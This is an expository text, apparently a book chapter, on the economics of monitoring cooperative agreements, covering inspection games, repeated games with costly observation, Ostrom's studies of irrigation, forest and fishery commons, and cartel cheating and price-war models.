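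Becker himself saw reasons to doubt that a severe enough penalty can make up for almost any shortage of inspections. If it could do so in all agreements, the cost of monitoring would hardly matter. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. Early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States also suggested that offenders usually respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. He inferred that offenders like risk, which would make a tiny chance of a huge penalty a poor deterrent.

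Ability to pay also limits how much a fine can deter. For a company with assets of 40, a fine of 990 is no more of a deterrent than a fine of 40 if either would close it down. The inspector then has to inspect at least 20 percent of the time, however large the legal fine. Rival states and cartel members face a similar limit. Their main penalty is to end cooperation, in which case the cheat loses 18 − 9*c* in the repeated game. A larger surplus or more patience would increase this loss, but writing a larger penalty into the treaty would not.

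Many punishments also hurt the punisher. A fine transfers money, so society loses almost nothing beyond the cost of collecting it. Prison takes away the offender's freedom, and the public pays for the guards and buildings. In the repeated game, the player who was cheated loses as much from ending cooperation as the cheat does, since both fall from 3 − *c* to 1. Once the cheating has happened, both would be better off forgetting it, but the threat won't deter a player who expects forgiveness. A harsher threat, such as a trade embargo that also ruins the exporter, may be even harder to believe.

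False alarms also reduce the value of cooperation. Suppose monitoring is free but has a 5 percent chance each round of wrongly reporting cheating, which ends cooperation forever. The value of the agreement to each honest player falls from 30 to about 24. Players then have less to lose by cheating, so the lowest detection probability that deters it rises from 11 to 21 percent. The players could agree on a milder punishment, such as a few rounds of cheating before they cooperate again. This would reduce the loss from each false alarm, but also the penalty for real cheating.

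Heavier fines and rarer inspections nearly cancel out in their effect on an honest party's average loss. Suppose 1 percent of inspections of honest parties wrongly find a violation. An honest party then loses an average of about 0.08 per period if the fine is 40 and the inspection rate is 20 percent, and about 0.1 if the fine is 9,990 and the rate is 0.1 percent. But in the second case, it has a one-in-100,000 chance each period of losing 9,990. A party that could not survive such a loss might refuse to sign, even if it meant to comply.

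An inspector can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before she acts, but she then misses more violations. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms harm both sides, full compliance is not an equilibrium unless she can commit. If the inspectee always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so she would stop inspecting. If she can credibly announce a standard of evidence and always inspects, she can choose the standard that deters cheating with the fewest false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend this to inspections spread over time and find that announced procedures can still induce compliance under reasonable assumptions.

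### What delay adds to the gain

A cheat usually keeps what he gained before anyone noticed. Even the 22 percent detection probability in the repeated game implies a delay, since a player who cheats every round will get away with it for four or five rounds on average. If the other player instead always finds out after *L* rounds and the cheat collects 5 − *c* in each of them, cheating does not pay as long as

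δ*ᴸ* ≥ 2/(4 − *c*).

With a discount factor of 0.9 and free monitoring, the agreement holds if cheating is detected within six rounds. If monitoring costs 1 a round, the limit falls to three rounds. Expensive monitoring has to be faster because it leaves the players less surplus to protect.

Avenhaus studies the same problem for a plant that inspectors check thoroughly at the end of each year. A violation earns the plant's owner more the longer it lasts, say 10 for a full year, and he pays a penalty when the inspectors discover it. With only the year-end check, he can start in January and collect 10, so the penalty has to be above 10 to deter him. If the inspectors also make one reliable visit in the middle of the year, he has only six months before the next check whether he starts in January or just after the visit, so a penalty above 5 is enough. Adding more visits at even intervals lowers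 this threshold further, to 2.5 with three visits and about 0.8 with twelve.

If the owner cannot tell when the check happens, as with some kinds of remote surveillance, a single check is a stronger deterrent because he can no longer wait for it to pass before he starts cheating. With reliable detection and no false alarms, Avenhaus's formulas imply that a penalty above about 3.7 is enough, provided the inspector correctly randomizes the timing over roughly the first 63 percent of the year. Hiding the timing of one check therefore reduces the necessary penalty by about a quarter, and it may cost much less than an extra visit.

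These calculations assume that the gain from cheating grows steadily and that a later penalty can outweigh it. Some violations instead become decisive at a certain point, so the response window is especially important in proposals to pause AI development. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". According to Avenhaus and Krieger, it sets critical times based on how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. These range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. To find a diversion within the critical time through visits alone, inspectors would have to visit a plutonium metal store about 52 times as often as a low-enriched uranium store.

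## Who has a reason to watch

The last section's repeated prisoner's dilemma assumed that both players pay for monitoring in every round. Suppose checking the other player's move costs 0.5 and always shows it correctly. If both players are keeping the agreement, each already knows what the check will show, so a player who skips it saves 0.5 and loses no information. Both players can work this out, but if neither checks, either can cheat and collect 5 instead of 3, round after round, without the other finding out. Players therefore need a reason to watch as well as a reason to comply, which is known as the second-order problem of monitoring.

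The inspector in the last section had the same problem and solved it by committing to an inspection rate. Parties who watch each other have no such inspector, and each would rather save the money that watching costs.

### Hidden and visible looks

*Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2003) models players who learn about each other's moves only by looking. If looking costs anything at all and nobody can see who looks, the trigger strategy (cooperate until the other side cheats once, then never again) fails. Every other strategy without some randomness fails for the same reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who use such strategies end up cheating in every round.

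If players can see each other look, a small change repairs the trigger strategy: each player also stops cooperating when the other fails to look. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 − 10*c*, where *c* is the cost of a look. The most profitable violation is to cheat and skip the look in the same round, which brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 14 in total. The agreement therefore holds if a look costs at most 1.6. (The limit in the last section was 1.78, because there a cheat still paid for monitoring.)

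Inspectors who sign in at a gate are easy to see, but Miyagawa and colleagues doubt that players could reliably observe spying or a quick glimpse. Even when a visit is visible, the inspector may walk through the plant without checking anything.

### Giving players a reason to look

A player has a reason to pay for monitoring only if what he learns might change what he does next, so he must be unsure what the other player did. But uncertainty is not enough. Suppose both players sometimes cheat at random, regardless of what has happened before. A player chooses at random only between options he finds equally good, so cheating must always be one of his best choices. He can therefore cheat forever without monitoring and do just as well.

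*The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2008) nevertheless proves that sufficiently patient players can cooperate at any level of observation cost, even if they cannot see whether others are watching them. This is the strongest theoretical objection to the claim that monitoring costs decide whether cooperation succeeds, because if cooperation is possible at every cost, a high cost alone cannot explain why it fails.

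Their solution resembles a test for a night watchman. A manager who cannot see him make his rounds could hide a few tokens along the route and ask in the morning how many he found. In the game, occasional planned lapses from cooperation serve as the tokens. The equilibrium, as Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) describe it in the working-paper version, works as follows:

1. In ordinary rounds, each player nearly always cooperates but occasionally lapses at random. After everyone has moved, a public random draw decides whether this is an inspection round, in which everyone should look at everyone else. Inspection rounds are rare. A player who has lapsed in one of them faces a chance of punishment just large enough to cancel what he gained, so he does not mind whether he lapses or not.
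2. If no punishment follows an inspection, another draw picks one player to take a test. He has to show whether a certain other player lapsed, and he answers through his next move in the game, using a code that everyone knows. If he did not look, he has to guess.
3. Nobody pays to look at his answer, because everyone who looked already knows what it should be. Instead, a referee judges it from noisy evidence that she gets for free, as a firm might from its own sales. She then approves or disapproves through her own next move. Her verdict is partly random, so the others have to look to learn it.
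4. The players return to ordinary rounds, on slightly better terms for the tested player if the referee approved and slightly worse terms if she did not. They also adjust the terms to make up for what each player gained or lost during the test.

The better terms last until the next inspection, which may be thousands of rounds away. Even a small improvement can therefore repay an expensive look. Roughly, a player will look if

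cost of a look < *q* × *b* / (1 − δ + μδ)

where *q* is how much skipping the look lowers his chance of getting the better terms, *b* is how much more those terms bring him per round than the worse ones, δ is the discount factor and μ is the chance of an inspection in each round. Suppose *q* is one in a thousand and *b* is 0.1. If a look costs 1, the discount factor has to be above 0.9999, and inspections must happen in fewer than about one round in 10,000. If a look costs 10, both requirements are ten times as strict. Another arrangement might need less patience, but this one shows how the theorem can allow any cost: the players look less often and care more about the distant future.

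The theorem also requires that players can make a perfectly accurate observation at some cost, that everyone sees the same random draws, and that each player's moves have some effect on another player's free evidence. The players do not need to talk, but the problem is easier if they can, because their reports of what they saw show who looked. Hino (2020), in *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost*, recounts that Ben-Porath and Kahneman proved a similar theorem in 2003 for players who make such reports.

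Hino sustains cooperation without talk or useful free evidence by having players randomise whether they look instead of which move they make. Each player cooperates but looks only some of the time, and stops cooperating after a round in which he did not look. A partner who cooperated in the last round may not have looked, and so may be about to stop, which gives each player a reason to check. But the proof covers only extremely small looking costs. With the payoffs used here, it lets players keep at least 90 percent of the gains from cooperation only if a look costs less than about two trillionths of a point.

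### When a look costs more than a round is worth

Shorter rounds make a discount factor of 0.9999 easier to reach, but they offer no advantage if the price of a look stays the same in dollars. That discount factor means discounting the future by about 0.1 percent a year with monthly rounds, far below ordinary interest rates, and by about 3.6 percent a year with daily rounds, which many firms could manage. But a day's cooperation is worth only about a thirtieth of a month's, so the same look costs about thirty times as much relative to the payoff from one round.

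In *High frequency repeated games with costly monitoring*, Lehrer and Solan (2018) study games in which rounds are very short and each check on the other player costs much more than one round's payoff. They argue that sending an inspection team or recruiting an informant takes a fixed effort, however short the period under inspection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium payoff is the one from mutual cheating, even though both players can see who checks and what the check shows, which should make cooperation easier.

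In the equilibrium that is best for one player, Ann, she will pay to look at Bob's first move only if she does at least as well as she would without looking. Since the look costs more than the round can bring her, the rest of the game would have to be worth more to her than the whole game was at the start, which is impossible because she is already in her best equilibrium. So Ann does not look in the first round, Bob can safely cheat, and her best equilibrium is no better for her than mutual cheating. With the payoffs used here, this argument rules out all cooperation if a look costs more than 4 points, whatever the discount factor.

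In some other games, the players can keep part of the gain from cooperation. Ann's payoff is limited to roughly the most she can get in a round in which Bob has no temptation to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma Bob is always tempted, so the players keep none of the gain.

Lehrer and Solan attribute the difference from the earlier theorem to the cost of a look, which in the earlier models stays bounded relative to one round's payoff. But the public draw matters too. In their model, players decide whether to look as they choose their moves, and no draw tells them when to look. Suppose we add a draw after each round that calls on both players to look one time in 50, and each player stops cooperating for good after seeing the other cheat or refuse to look. If a look costs 10 points and the discount factor is 0.99, each player nets an average of 2.8 a round, compared with 1 from mutual cheating.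 Losing that difference forever costs a player about 178 points, while refusing to look saves only 10. Cheating brings 2 at once, plus an average of 0.2 from skipping looks, but it carries a one-in-50 chance of losing the 178, an expected loss of about 3.6. So cooperation holds even though each look costs far more than 4 points.

Without the draw, Ann would have to decide for herself to look one time in 50. She would do so only if each look earned her better terms worth 10 points, and after enough looks in a row, Bob would owe her more points than the game could provide. With the draw, she looks because refusing would end the agreement, so she doesn't need a reward each time. The draw has to come after the players have moved, or they would know when it was safe to cheat. In practice, violations must therefore leave traces that last until the inspection.

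### When no look is conclusive

Both results assume that a player who pays to monitor learns exactly what the other did. Often the parties can't learn this at any price and have to rely on evidence such as the noisy prices that cartel members see. Sugaya and Wolitzky's inequality from the last section then limits cooperation even if monitoring is free and everyone does it.

Whether cooperation can succeed depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ, which is roughly how much evidence against a cheater would build up over the time the players care about. If evidence arrives half as fast, they have to care about a period twice as long. Sugaya and Wolitzky work out the numbers for a prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds. To get within 10 percent of the payoff from full cooperation, the players need a ratio of at least 2, but the proof that they can get that close only applies from a ratio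 of about 340. Between those ratios, the theory does not settle whether they can, so it can rule out some agreements but is much less useful for showing that a particular agreement will work.

### Large groups

In a large group, each member has even less reason to watch, because everyone benefits if somebody else does it. A member who finds a cheat also has to convince the others before they can punish the cheat together. Lehrer and Solan raise this as a difficulty in extending their model beyond two players.

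Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, ask how much information a growing group needs to cooperate. They measure this information by *K*, the amount by which the public evidence from each round reduces uncertainty about what the *N* members did. They assume that members sometimes make mistakes, so cheating is never the only explanation for a bad result. Let δ be the weight members put on the next round's payoffs relative to this round's. If (1 − δ)*N*/*K* grows without limit as the group grows, members behave almost as if there were no future. So for a given level of patience, the information needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of members.

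Random auditing comes close to this limit. In each round, a public draw picks a few members, and everyone learns what those members did. Suppose a member gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 a round forever if an audit catches him. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future loss is worth 18, so a one-in-nine chance of an audit deters him, and one audit per round can cover nine members. At 0.99, the loss is worth 198, so a one-in-99 chance is enough, and one audit per round can cover 99 members.

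Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that auditing works if (1 − δ)*N* log(*N*)/*K* shrinks towards zero. Their guarantee is therefore weaker than the limit by a factor of log *N*, which is about 7 for a thousand members and 14 for a million. The proof needs the extra factor because audits will, by chance, pick some members far more often than others, and these differences even out only over a long enough stretch of rounds.

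The alternative is to measure only the group's total, such as the overall catch from a lake, and punish everyone if it looks bad. The total contains some information about every member, but in a large group with random mistakes, a single cheat hardly changes the chance that it will trigger punishment. The penalty therefore has to be enormous to deter cheating without constantly punishing everyone for bad luck. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if members always act alike and are punished together, the patience they need grows almost exponentially with the size of the group. Under random auditing, it grows only slightly faster than in proportion to group size.

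Random auditing also keeps the cost per member almost constant as the group grows. If an audit costs 20 points and one is enough for 99 members, each pays about 0.2 a round, and a group ten times the size needs about ten times as many audits. But the model does not explain why anyone would pay, because its members get the public evidence for free. Each member would rather let the others pay, so the group has to make contributions visible and punish those who do not pay, just as the two players punished a visible failure to look. Some farmers avoid much of this problem because they watch one another while using the water.

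### What a short horizon changes

Miyagawa and colleagues fix the cost of a look and ask whether players with enough patience could cooperate. The parties to a real agreement cannot choose how patient to be. They may expect a rival to close or a technology to become obsolete, so they need to know what they can afford to pay for a look given the time they have. When rounds are very short and a public draw decides when to look, the limit from the last section becomes

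cost of a look ≤ *HG*² / 4*T*

where *G* is each party's yearly surplus before monitoring costs and *T* is the yearly gain from cheating. *H* is the horizon in years, or one divided by the yearly discount rate. The length of a round has dropped out of the formula, so dealing with each other more often does not help unless it also makes looks cheaper or more informative.

The two dye works could not afford to sample day and night, but surprise visits might have been enough. Suppose they hire a laboratory to visit both plants at random times, and each pays a retainer equivalent to $1,000 per visit. The agreement is worth $4,000 a year to each plant before paying for the visits, and a plant that secretly left its waste untreated would gain an extra $3,000 a year.

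| Horizon | Average number of visits needed |
|---|---|
| 10 years | One every 13 years |
| 1 year | One a year |
| 6 months | No number is enough |

With a ten-year horizon, monitoring costs almost nothing, as the folk theorem would suggest. But in the first row, an owner could cheat for 13 years, on average, before a visit caught him, and cooperation holds only if he believes that his neighbour would then never cooperate again. If he expects her to forgive him after a year or two, they need many more visits.

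With a one-year horizon, the visits use up a quarter of the surplus. With a horizon below nine months, the agreement fails however often the visits occur, because visiting often enough to deter cheating would cost too much of what the owners are trying to protect. The fact that more patient parties could have cooperated doesn't help an agreement this short. Lehrer and Solan's result is more relevant when a look is expensive compared with what is at stake between looks and each party decides for itself when to look. A public draw removes the need to pay the watcher for each look, but it cannot lengthen the horizon. The parties would have to make each visit cheaper or inspect something that keeps a record of the past, such as sediment below the outfall, so that one visit can reveal months of cheating.

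## Shared monitoring of water, fisheries and forests

The dye works had to pay for visits because neither owner had any other reason to be at the other's outfall. Farmers who share a canal need to be at the water anyway, and from there they can see what their neighbours take. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied canals, pastures, forests and fisheries that many people use together. Economists call these *common-pool resources*, meaning that whatever one person takes is gone for the others and that it is hard to keep anyone out. Ostrom describes communities that have managed such resources for centuries, often under rules that let them monitor use with little effort or expense, although many scholars expected users to ruin the resources unless the state took control or private owners divided them up.

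### Taking turns in Valencia

Around the city of Valencia in eastern Spain, farmers irrigate about 16,000 hectares with water from the Turia River. Most of the farms cover less than one hectare. Rain is scarce, and when the river is low, as it usually is for part of the year, the farmers take turns:

1. The water goes to one side channel at a time, and within each channel it passes from the farm at the head to the farm at the tail.
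2. When it reaches a farm, the farmer opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need. He has no time limit, but he may not waste water.
3. The next farmer waits nearby, because if his gate is still shut when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next rotation.
4. When the first farmer has finished, the second takes over, and the third gets ready.

In Valencia, the farmer whose turn to irrigate is ending would like to carry on, and the next farmer would like to start early. Each stops the other by being there. Monitoring takes no extra effort, since both came to water their fields. The farmers would therefore keep coming even if everyone followed the rules, whereas the inspector in the earlier model would stop visiting.

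In the nearby districts of Murcia and Orihuela, each farmer instead irrigates for a fixed period. His neighbour can tell by the clock whether he has run over, whereas neighbours in Valencia might disagree about whether a field still needs water. But a fixed period is less flexible, and a farmer doesn't know how much water will flow during it. In a severe drought, Valencia's officials decide how long each farmer may irrigate based on the state of his crops, so someone has to inspect the fields as well as the gates.

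On the canals around Valencia, a farmer waiting at his gate can't see someone upstream open a gate out of turn, so the farmers pay guards, called ditch-riders, to patrol. The guards answer to an official whom the farmers elect and who must farm land on the same canal. He can lose his job if he or his guards share out the water unfairly. Anyone with a complaint can take it to a water court that meets every Thursday outside the city's cathedral. The court uses no lawyers and decides on the spot, usually in front of a crowd of other farmers.

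Books of fines survive from 1443 and 1486 for Castellón, a similar system nearby, and list 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Using the historian Thomas Glick's work on these books, Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households had some 25 turns each a year, which gave them 25,000 opportunities to steal water. The books record about 200 thefts a year, less than 1 percent of the opportunities. Nobody knows how many thefts went unnoticed, but even if three out of four did, the rate would be only about 3 percent.

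The accuser received a third of each fine and the chief official two thirds, so both had a reason to pursue offenders. But the fines were tiny, a few pennies at most. In the inspection game, if the fine is only a tenth of what a thief would gain, he is deterred only if he expects to be caught at least 91 percent of the time. A neighbour at the next gate may catch him that often, and can also stop the theft before he gains much. Being caught was also humiliating, which may have deterred thieves more than the fines did.

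Ostrom thinks heavy fines could have done harm. A farmer who usually obeys the rules may steal water once to save a dying crop, and a harsh penalty could turn him against the whole arrangement. Two thirds of the people fined in a given year were fined only once. In the long-lived systems she studied, penalties typically start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.

Garrido (2011) points out that Ostrom relied on works that portray the Spanish irrigators as democratic and able to change their own rules, a view that most Spanish specialists reject. This weakens Valencia as an example of self-government, but it matters less for what a farmer can see from his gate, which depends on the order in which farmers take water and not on who wrote the rules.

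### Making violations easy to see

Someone who cuts too much wood in a shared forest harms every other user a little, and probably none of them is there to see it, unlike the next farmer in line for irrigation water. In the Japanese villages that Margaret McKean studied, the common mountain was closed except on certain days. On closed days, guards didn't have to measure what anyone had taken, because anyone they met on the mountain was breaking the rules.

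When the villagers cut winter fodder, each household sent one adult, and everyone started when the temple bell rang. They moved across the slope in a line, partly to avoid injuring each other with their sickles. Later they tied the grass into equal bundles and drew lots for them. Torbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, had a similar system for timber. The forester marked the trees, and teams of villagers cut them and piled the logs into roughly equal stacks. A lottery then assigned the stacks to households, so a team that made one stack bigger than the others would probably have benefited someone else.

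These rules are easy to enforce partly because they are crude. In Hirano, one of the Japanese villages, a guard found thirty people on the closed mountain, among them the heads of leading families. They needed poles for their vegetable plots and thought the village headman had set the opening date so late that they would lose their crops. They still had to make a donation to the village school, in place of the usual fine in sake, which the guards kept. A rule that took account of each family's crops would have avoided the dispute but required much more checking.

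Trawick (2001), in *Successfully Governing the Commons*, describes a village in the Peruvian Andes where water is scarce but conflict is rare. He attributes this to rules that irrigators have a strong incentive to obey, because the rules treat them equally and make water use transparent. Equal treatment probably also helps with monitoring, since a farmer who knows his own entitlement knows his neighbour's.

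Ostrom also has an answer to the second-order problem of who will bother to monitor. A farmer who is willing to keep the rules as long as most others do wants to know whether they are keeping them. A look that finds no cheating is useful to him because it tells him that he isn't being taken advantage of. As in the models of costly observation, he has to be unsure what he will find. Wanting to know may not be enough reason for him to make an expensive inspection, but it can easily be enough for a glance along the canal.

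Ostrom lists eight "design principles" that her successful cases share, including graduated penalties and monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them. She calls the list speculative and does not say that any of the principles is necessary. Her cases alone could not show that monitoring caused the success, since communities that last for centuries may have many other advantages.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

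*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested some of these ideas in experiments where players repeatedly divided an endowment between a safe investment and a shared pool, whose returns fell as the group put more in. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not enforce agreements. Others could pay to fine one another but could not talk. A third set talked once and could then impose fines.

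*Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, recounts that players who could neither talk nor fine each other overused the pool. Talking alone raised their joint earnings, although standard theory predicts that it should not help, since players can break unenforceable promises without penalty. Fines alone led players to hold back somewhat, even though the theory predicts that selfish players would not pay to punish others. But the fees and fines together cost more than this restraint was worth. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, even after those costs, and seldom had to fine anyone.

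Janssen, Lee and Tyson report that other experiments have reproduced the effects of both communication and costly fines, but the evidence for fines is less consistent. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, players who could punish each other neither cooperated more nor got more out of the resource, whether or not they could also make informal agreements. Informal agreements worked better than punishment. Unlike many earlier studies of punishment, the experiment used a resource whose benefits did not rise linearly with contributions, and real fisheries and forests are usually more like this.

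As in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the players learned about past play at no cost, so monitoring costs cannot explain why talking helped. A few minutes of conversation may be enough for the players to agree on what everyone should do, which is a bargaining problem, and to believe that the others will do it. Talk may be less effective among thousands of people who have never met, or among firms with large sums at stake.

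### Do people look after the forests they watch?

In *Local Enforcement and Better Forests*, Gibson, Williams and Ostrom (2005) compared 178 groups of forest users, mostly local people, though about a fifth were official agencies. They asked how regularly each group checked on its members and punished offenders, and how the group thought its forest had changed over time. The table uses counts from a preliminary version by Gibson and colleagues. In the table, social capital means how much members cooperated on other activities in the forest, and a group counts as formally organised if it had meetings and officials.

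| Type of group | Favourable forest condition with little enforcement | Favourable forest condition with regular enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Low social capital | 19 of 60 (32%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| High social capital | 6 of 28 (21%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Low dependence on the forest | 7 of 24 (29%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| High dependence on the forest | 17 of 61 (28%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| No formal organisation | 11 of 67 (16%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
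| Formal organisation | 14 of 25 (56%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |

People who trust each other may both monitor more and look after the forest better, so such data could attribute the effects of trust to monitoring. Of the groups with high social capital, 46 percent enforced their rules regularly, compared with 30 percent of the others. But trust does not seem to explain the result. Regular enforcement was associated with better forests at both levels of social capital, and without it, groups with high social capital did no better than the rest. However, joint activities are only a rough measure of trust.

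Formal organisation is a stronger alternative explanation. About 65 percent of the organised groups enforced their rules regularly, against 15 percent of the unorganised ones. Among organised groups, the gap in favourable results between those with regular enforcement and those with little shrinks to 9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Where enforcement was weak, organised groups were more than three times as likely as unorganised ones to have a favourable result. Gibson and colleagues conclude that enforcement "dominates all other factors", but these figures suggest that meetings and officials may help in other ways, perhaps by letting people talk. In their regression with all the factors, which covered only 71 groups, none was statistically significant.

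The direction of cause is also uncertain, as Gibson and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers had rarely visited a forest more than once. Villagers might guard a forest because it is in good condition and worth guarding. They also judged the results of their own efforts, and people who patrol a forest may like to think it is improving. *Forest commons and local enforcement* finds a strong link between local enforcement and forest regeneration in data from nine countries, even after allowing for group size, forest size and the forest's commercial importance. Those adjustments make some rival explanations less likely, but they can't account for differences that nobody measured.

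*Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management across Contexts* (Slough et al., 2021) reports coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, some on water and others on forests. The researchers chose at random which of several hundred communities would receive help to set up monitoring. Most of those chosen took up monitoring. On average, the chosen communities used the resource somewhat less than the others, and their users became a little more satisfied and better informed. Because the choice was random, greater trust at the outset cannot explain the difference.

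The effects were modest. Communities received training, regular observation and reports back to residents together, so the trials can't separate the effect of observation from that of meeting and talking about the resource. The trials also covered roughly the first year, whereas a farmer in Valencia might expect to deal with the same neighbours for life. They randomised monitoring but not the power to punish, so they don't show how much larger the effects would be where users can act on what they see.

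### When everyone can see and nobody can act

Fishers at Mawelle, a village on the south coast of Sri Lanka, could monitor each other with almost no effort. They caught fish with nets half a mile long, which they launched from a beach with room for only two at a time. To share the best catches, they gave each net a place in a sequence. Paul Alexander, who spent two years there, never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, although the village was otherwise violent.

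The fishers failed to limit the number of nets. Eight people normally shared a net, so with 20 nets each share brought in 1/160 of the catch. If a man with one share left it to two sons, each would get 1/320. But if one of them joined in building a twenty-first net, he would get 1/168 from his share in it, nearly twice as much, while every existing share would lose only about 5 percent of its value. Twenty or thirty nets would have been enough for the beach, but there were 71 by 1945.

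A 1933 law had limited the nets to those already in use, but officials did not enforce it. After several petitions from the village, an official capped the number at 77 in 1946, which slowed the growth in the number of nets. Then, in the 1960s, two local faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more. The other fishers at first kept the new nets out of the rotation. One family owned shares in both net 1 and net 84, the last of the old nets. When net 84's turn came, the family launched net 1 instead, which restarted the sequence before any new net could join. This worked twice. At the next attempt, in 1966, the two sides fought at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns.

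Everyone on the beach already knew which nets were new and who owned them, so better monitoring would not have helped. The fishers lacked the authority to exclude newcomers, and the people who had that authority gained more from the newcomers' support than from excluding them. By 1971 the average net went into the water only seven times a year.

Kirindi Oya, an irrigation project in Sri Lanka's dry zone, had the same problem with existing users. Rice farmers flooded their fields for as long as they could, partly to keep down weeds, and those at the far end of the canals ran short of water. By the mid-1970s there had been 200 reports of water theft, but officials had pursued none of them, so the thieves had no penalty to fear and no reason to stop. One illegal channel watered about 80 acres for some fifteen years.

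Local secretaries regularly took farmers to court for not paying the acreage tax, which funded the secretaries' salaries, but not for stealing water, although they could have. On other Sri Lankan projects, police treated water theft as trivial, courts imposed very light fines, and two young technicians admitted ignoring offences because they feared assault. In Castellón, by contrast, accusers received part of the fine and had the support of a court.

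Kirindi Oya had other problems besides the lack of punishment. Many of the farmers were poor settlers with few ties to one another, and the canals had too few gates to control the flow. Such conditions can change. At Gal Oya, a much larger Sri Lankan project with broken canals and bitter relations between farmers and officials, organisers helped the farmers build their own associations from the bottom up, and Ostrom reports a dramatic recovery.

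## Secret cheating in cartels and long-distance trade

A member of a cartel (a group of rival firms that agree to keep prices high) can cheat by offering a customer a discount in private. The other members seldom see this as clearly as a farmer waiting at the next gate sees his neighbour take water out of turn. Customers pay for a cartel's gains, so the public usually benefits when it fails. But its members have the same difficulty monitoring one another as the parties to more useful agreements.

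### Telling a cheat from bad luck

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, starts with firms that have agreed on a price. Each could earn more by secretly undercutting it. The others seldom see the discount, but they do see customers leaving, which also happens for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20 may be unlucky, since that happens about 8 percent of the time with a fair die. Losing 40 in 100 happens about 2 percent of the time, and losing 400 in 1,000 practically never. A firm that cheats carefully therefore keeps its gains small enough to look like chance.

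Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain this way. Suppose there are ten sellers and 100 buyers, and 90 percent of buyers normally stay with their supplier. A price-cutter can raise his sales by 5.4 percent at the expense of any one rival before that rival suspects him, or by about half if he does the same to all nine. If the nine pool their records, he can gain only about 29 percent before they suspect him. But pooling costs money, and one of the firms contributing records may be cheating too.

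Cheating is also easier to hide when customers are large, because a firm needs to give fewer discounts to win the same sales. If rivals have a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of exposure, and one that gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be exposed. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to keep to the agreed price for small shops while secretly undercutting each other for large chains. Cheating is easiest to detect when governments open sealed bids in public, because everyone learns the winning price.

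Some cartels inspected their members' accounts, but Stigler thought this gave limited assurance, since a firm can disguise a discount as another favour. Buyers know what they really paid, but they often invent offers to see whether another seller will match them. A cartel with weak monitoring may still survive if it sets its price only slightly above the competitive level, because its members then gain little by cheating. Monitoring costs can therefore reduce how much firms cooperate without ending the agreement.

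Stigler's evidence was thin, as he admitted. In American steel in 1939, average discounts were largest on the products whose prices varied most between buyers. He took this as a sign that poor information encourages price-cutting. But discounts that only some buyers receive would make prices vary whether or not poor information had encouraged them.

### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, show how firms might keep an agreement when the evidence is this poor:

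1. The firms agree to hold down output and choose a trigger price, below which they will stop cooperating for a while.
2. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls if somebody produces too much, but also if demand is weak.
3. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm raises its output to the level it would choose without an agreement. This price war lasts a fixed number of weeks.
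4. The firms then return to low output until the price next falls below the trigger.

A firm that produces too much earns more this week but makes a price war more likely. If the trigger price and the length of the war are right, the extra risk outweighs the gain, so nobody cheats. Weak demand still sometimes pushes the price below the trigger, and the firms then fight a price war even though they all know nobody cheated. They have to, because each firm would start to cheat if low prices had no consequences.

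In Green and Porter's example, each normal week has a 2.5 percent chance of ending in a price war that lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore have about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time in it. Suppose a week of cooperation is worth 3 points to each firm and a week of war 1 point, as in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. Each firm averages 2.6 points a week, so false alarms eliminate a fifth of the 2-point gain from cooperating.

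A war costs each firm about 16 points, after allowing for the wars it would have fought anyway. A firm that could gain 2 points by cheating for a week will therefore be deterred only if cheating raises the chance of a war from 2.5 percent to at least 15 percent. If the price is too weak a sign of cheating for that, the firms need longer wars or a different trigger. They can also aim for a smaller profit in normal weeks, which reduces the temptation to cheat and lets them fight less.

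Economists had usually read repeated price wars as evidence that a cartel was collapsing. In this model, the wars hold it together.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested the idea on the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel that set rates for carrying freight, mainly grain, from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Using weekly data from 1880 to 1886, he concluded that the railways had switched between cooperation and price wars, because changes in demand and costs alone did not adequately explain the movements in rates and tonnage. He estimated that, under the same conditions, rates were 66 percent higher in cooperative periods than in price wars, tonnage 33 percent lower, and revenue 11 percent higher. Green and Porter's example of one ten-week war a year is close to his estimates.

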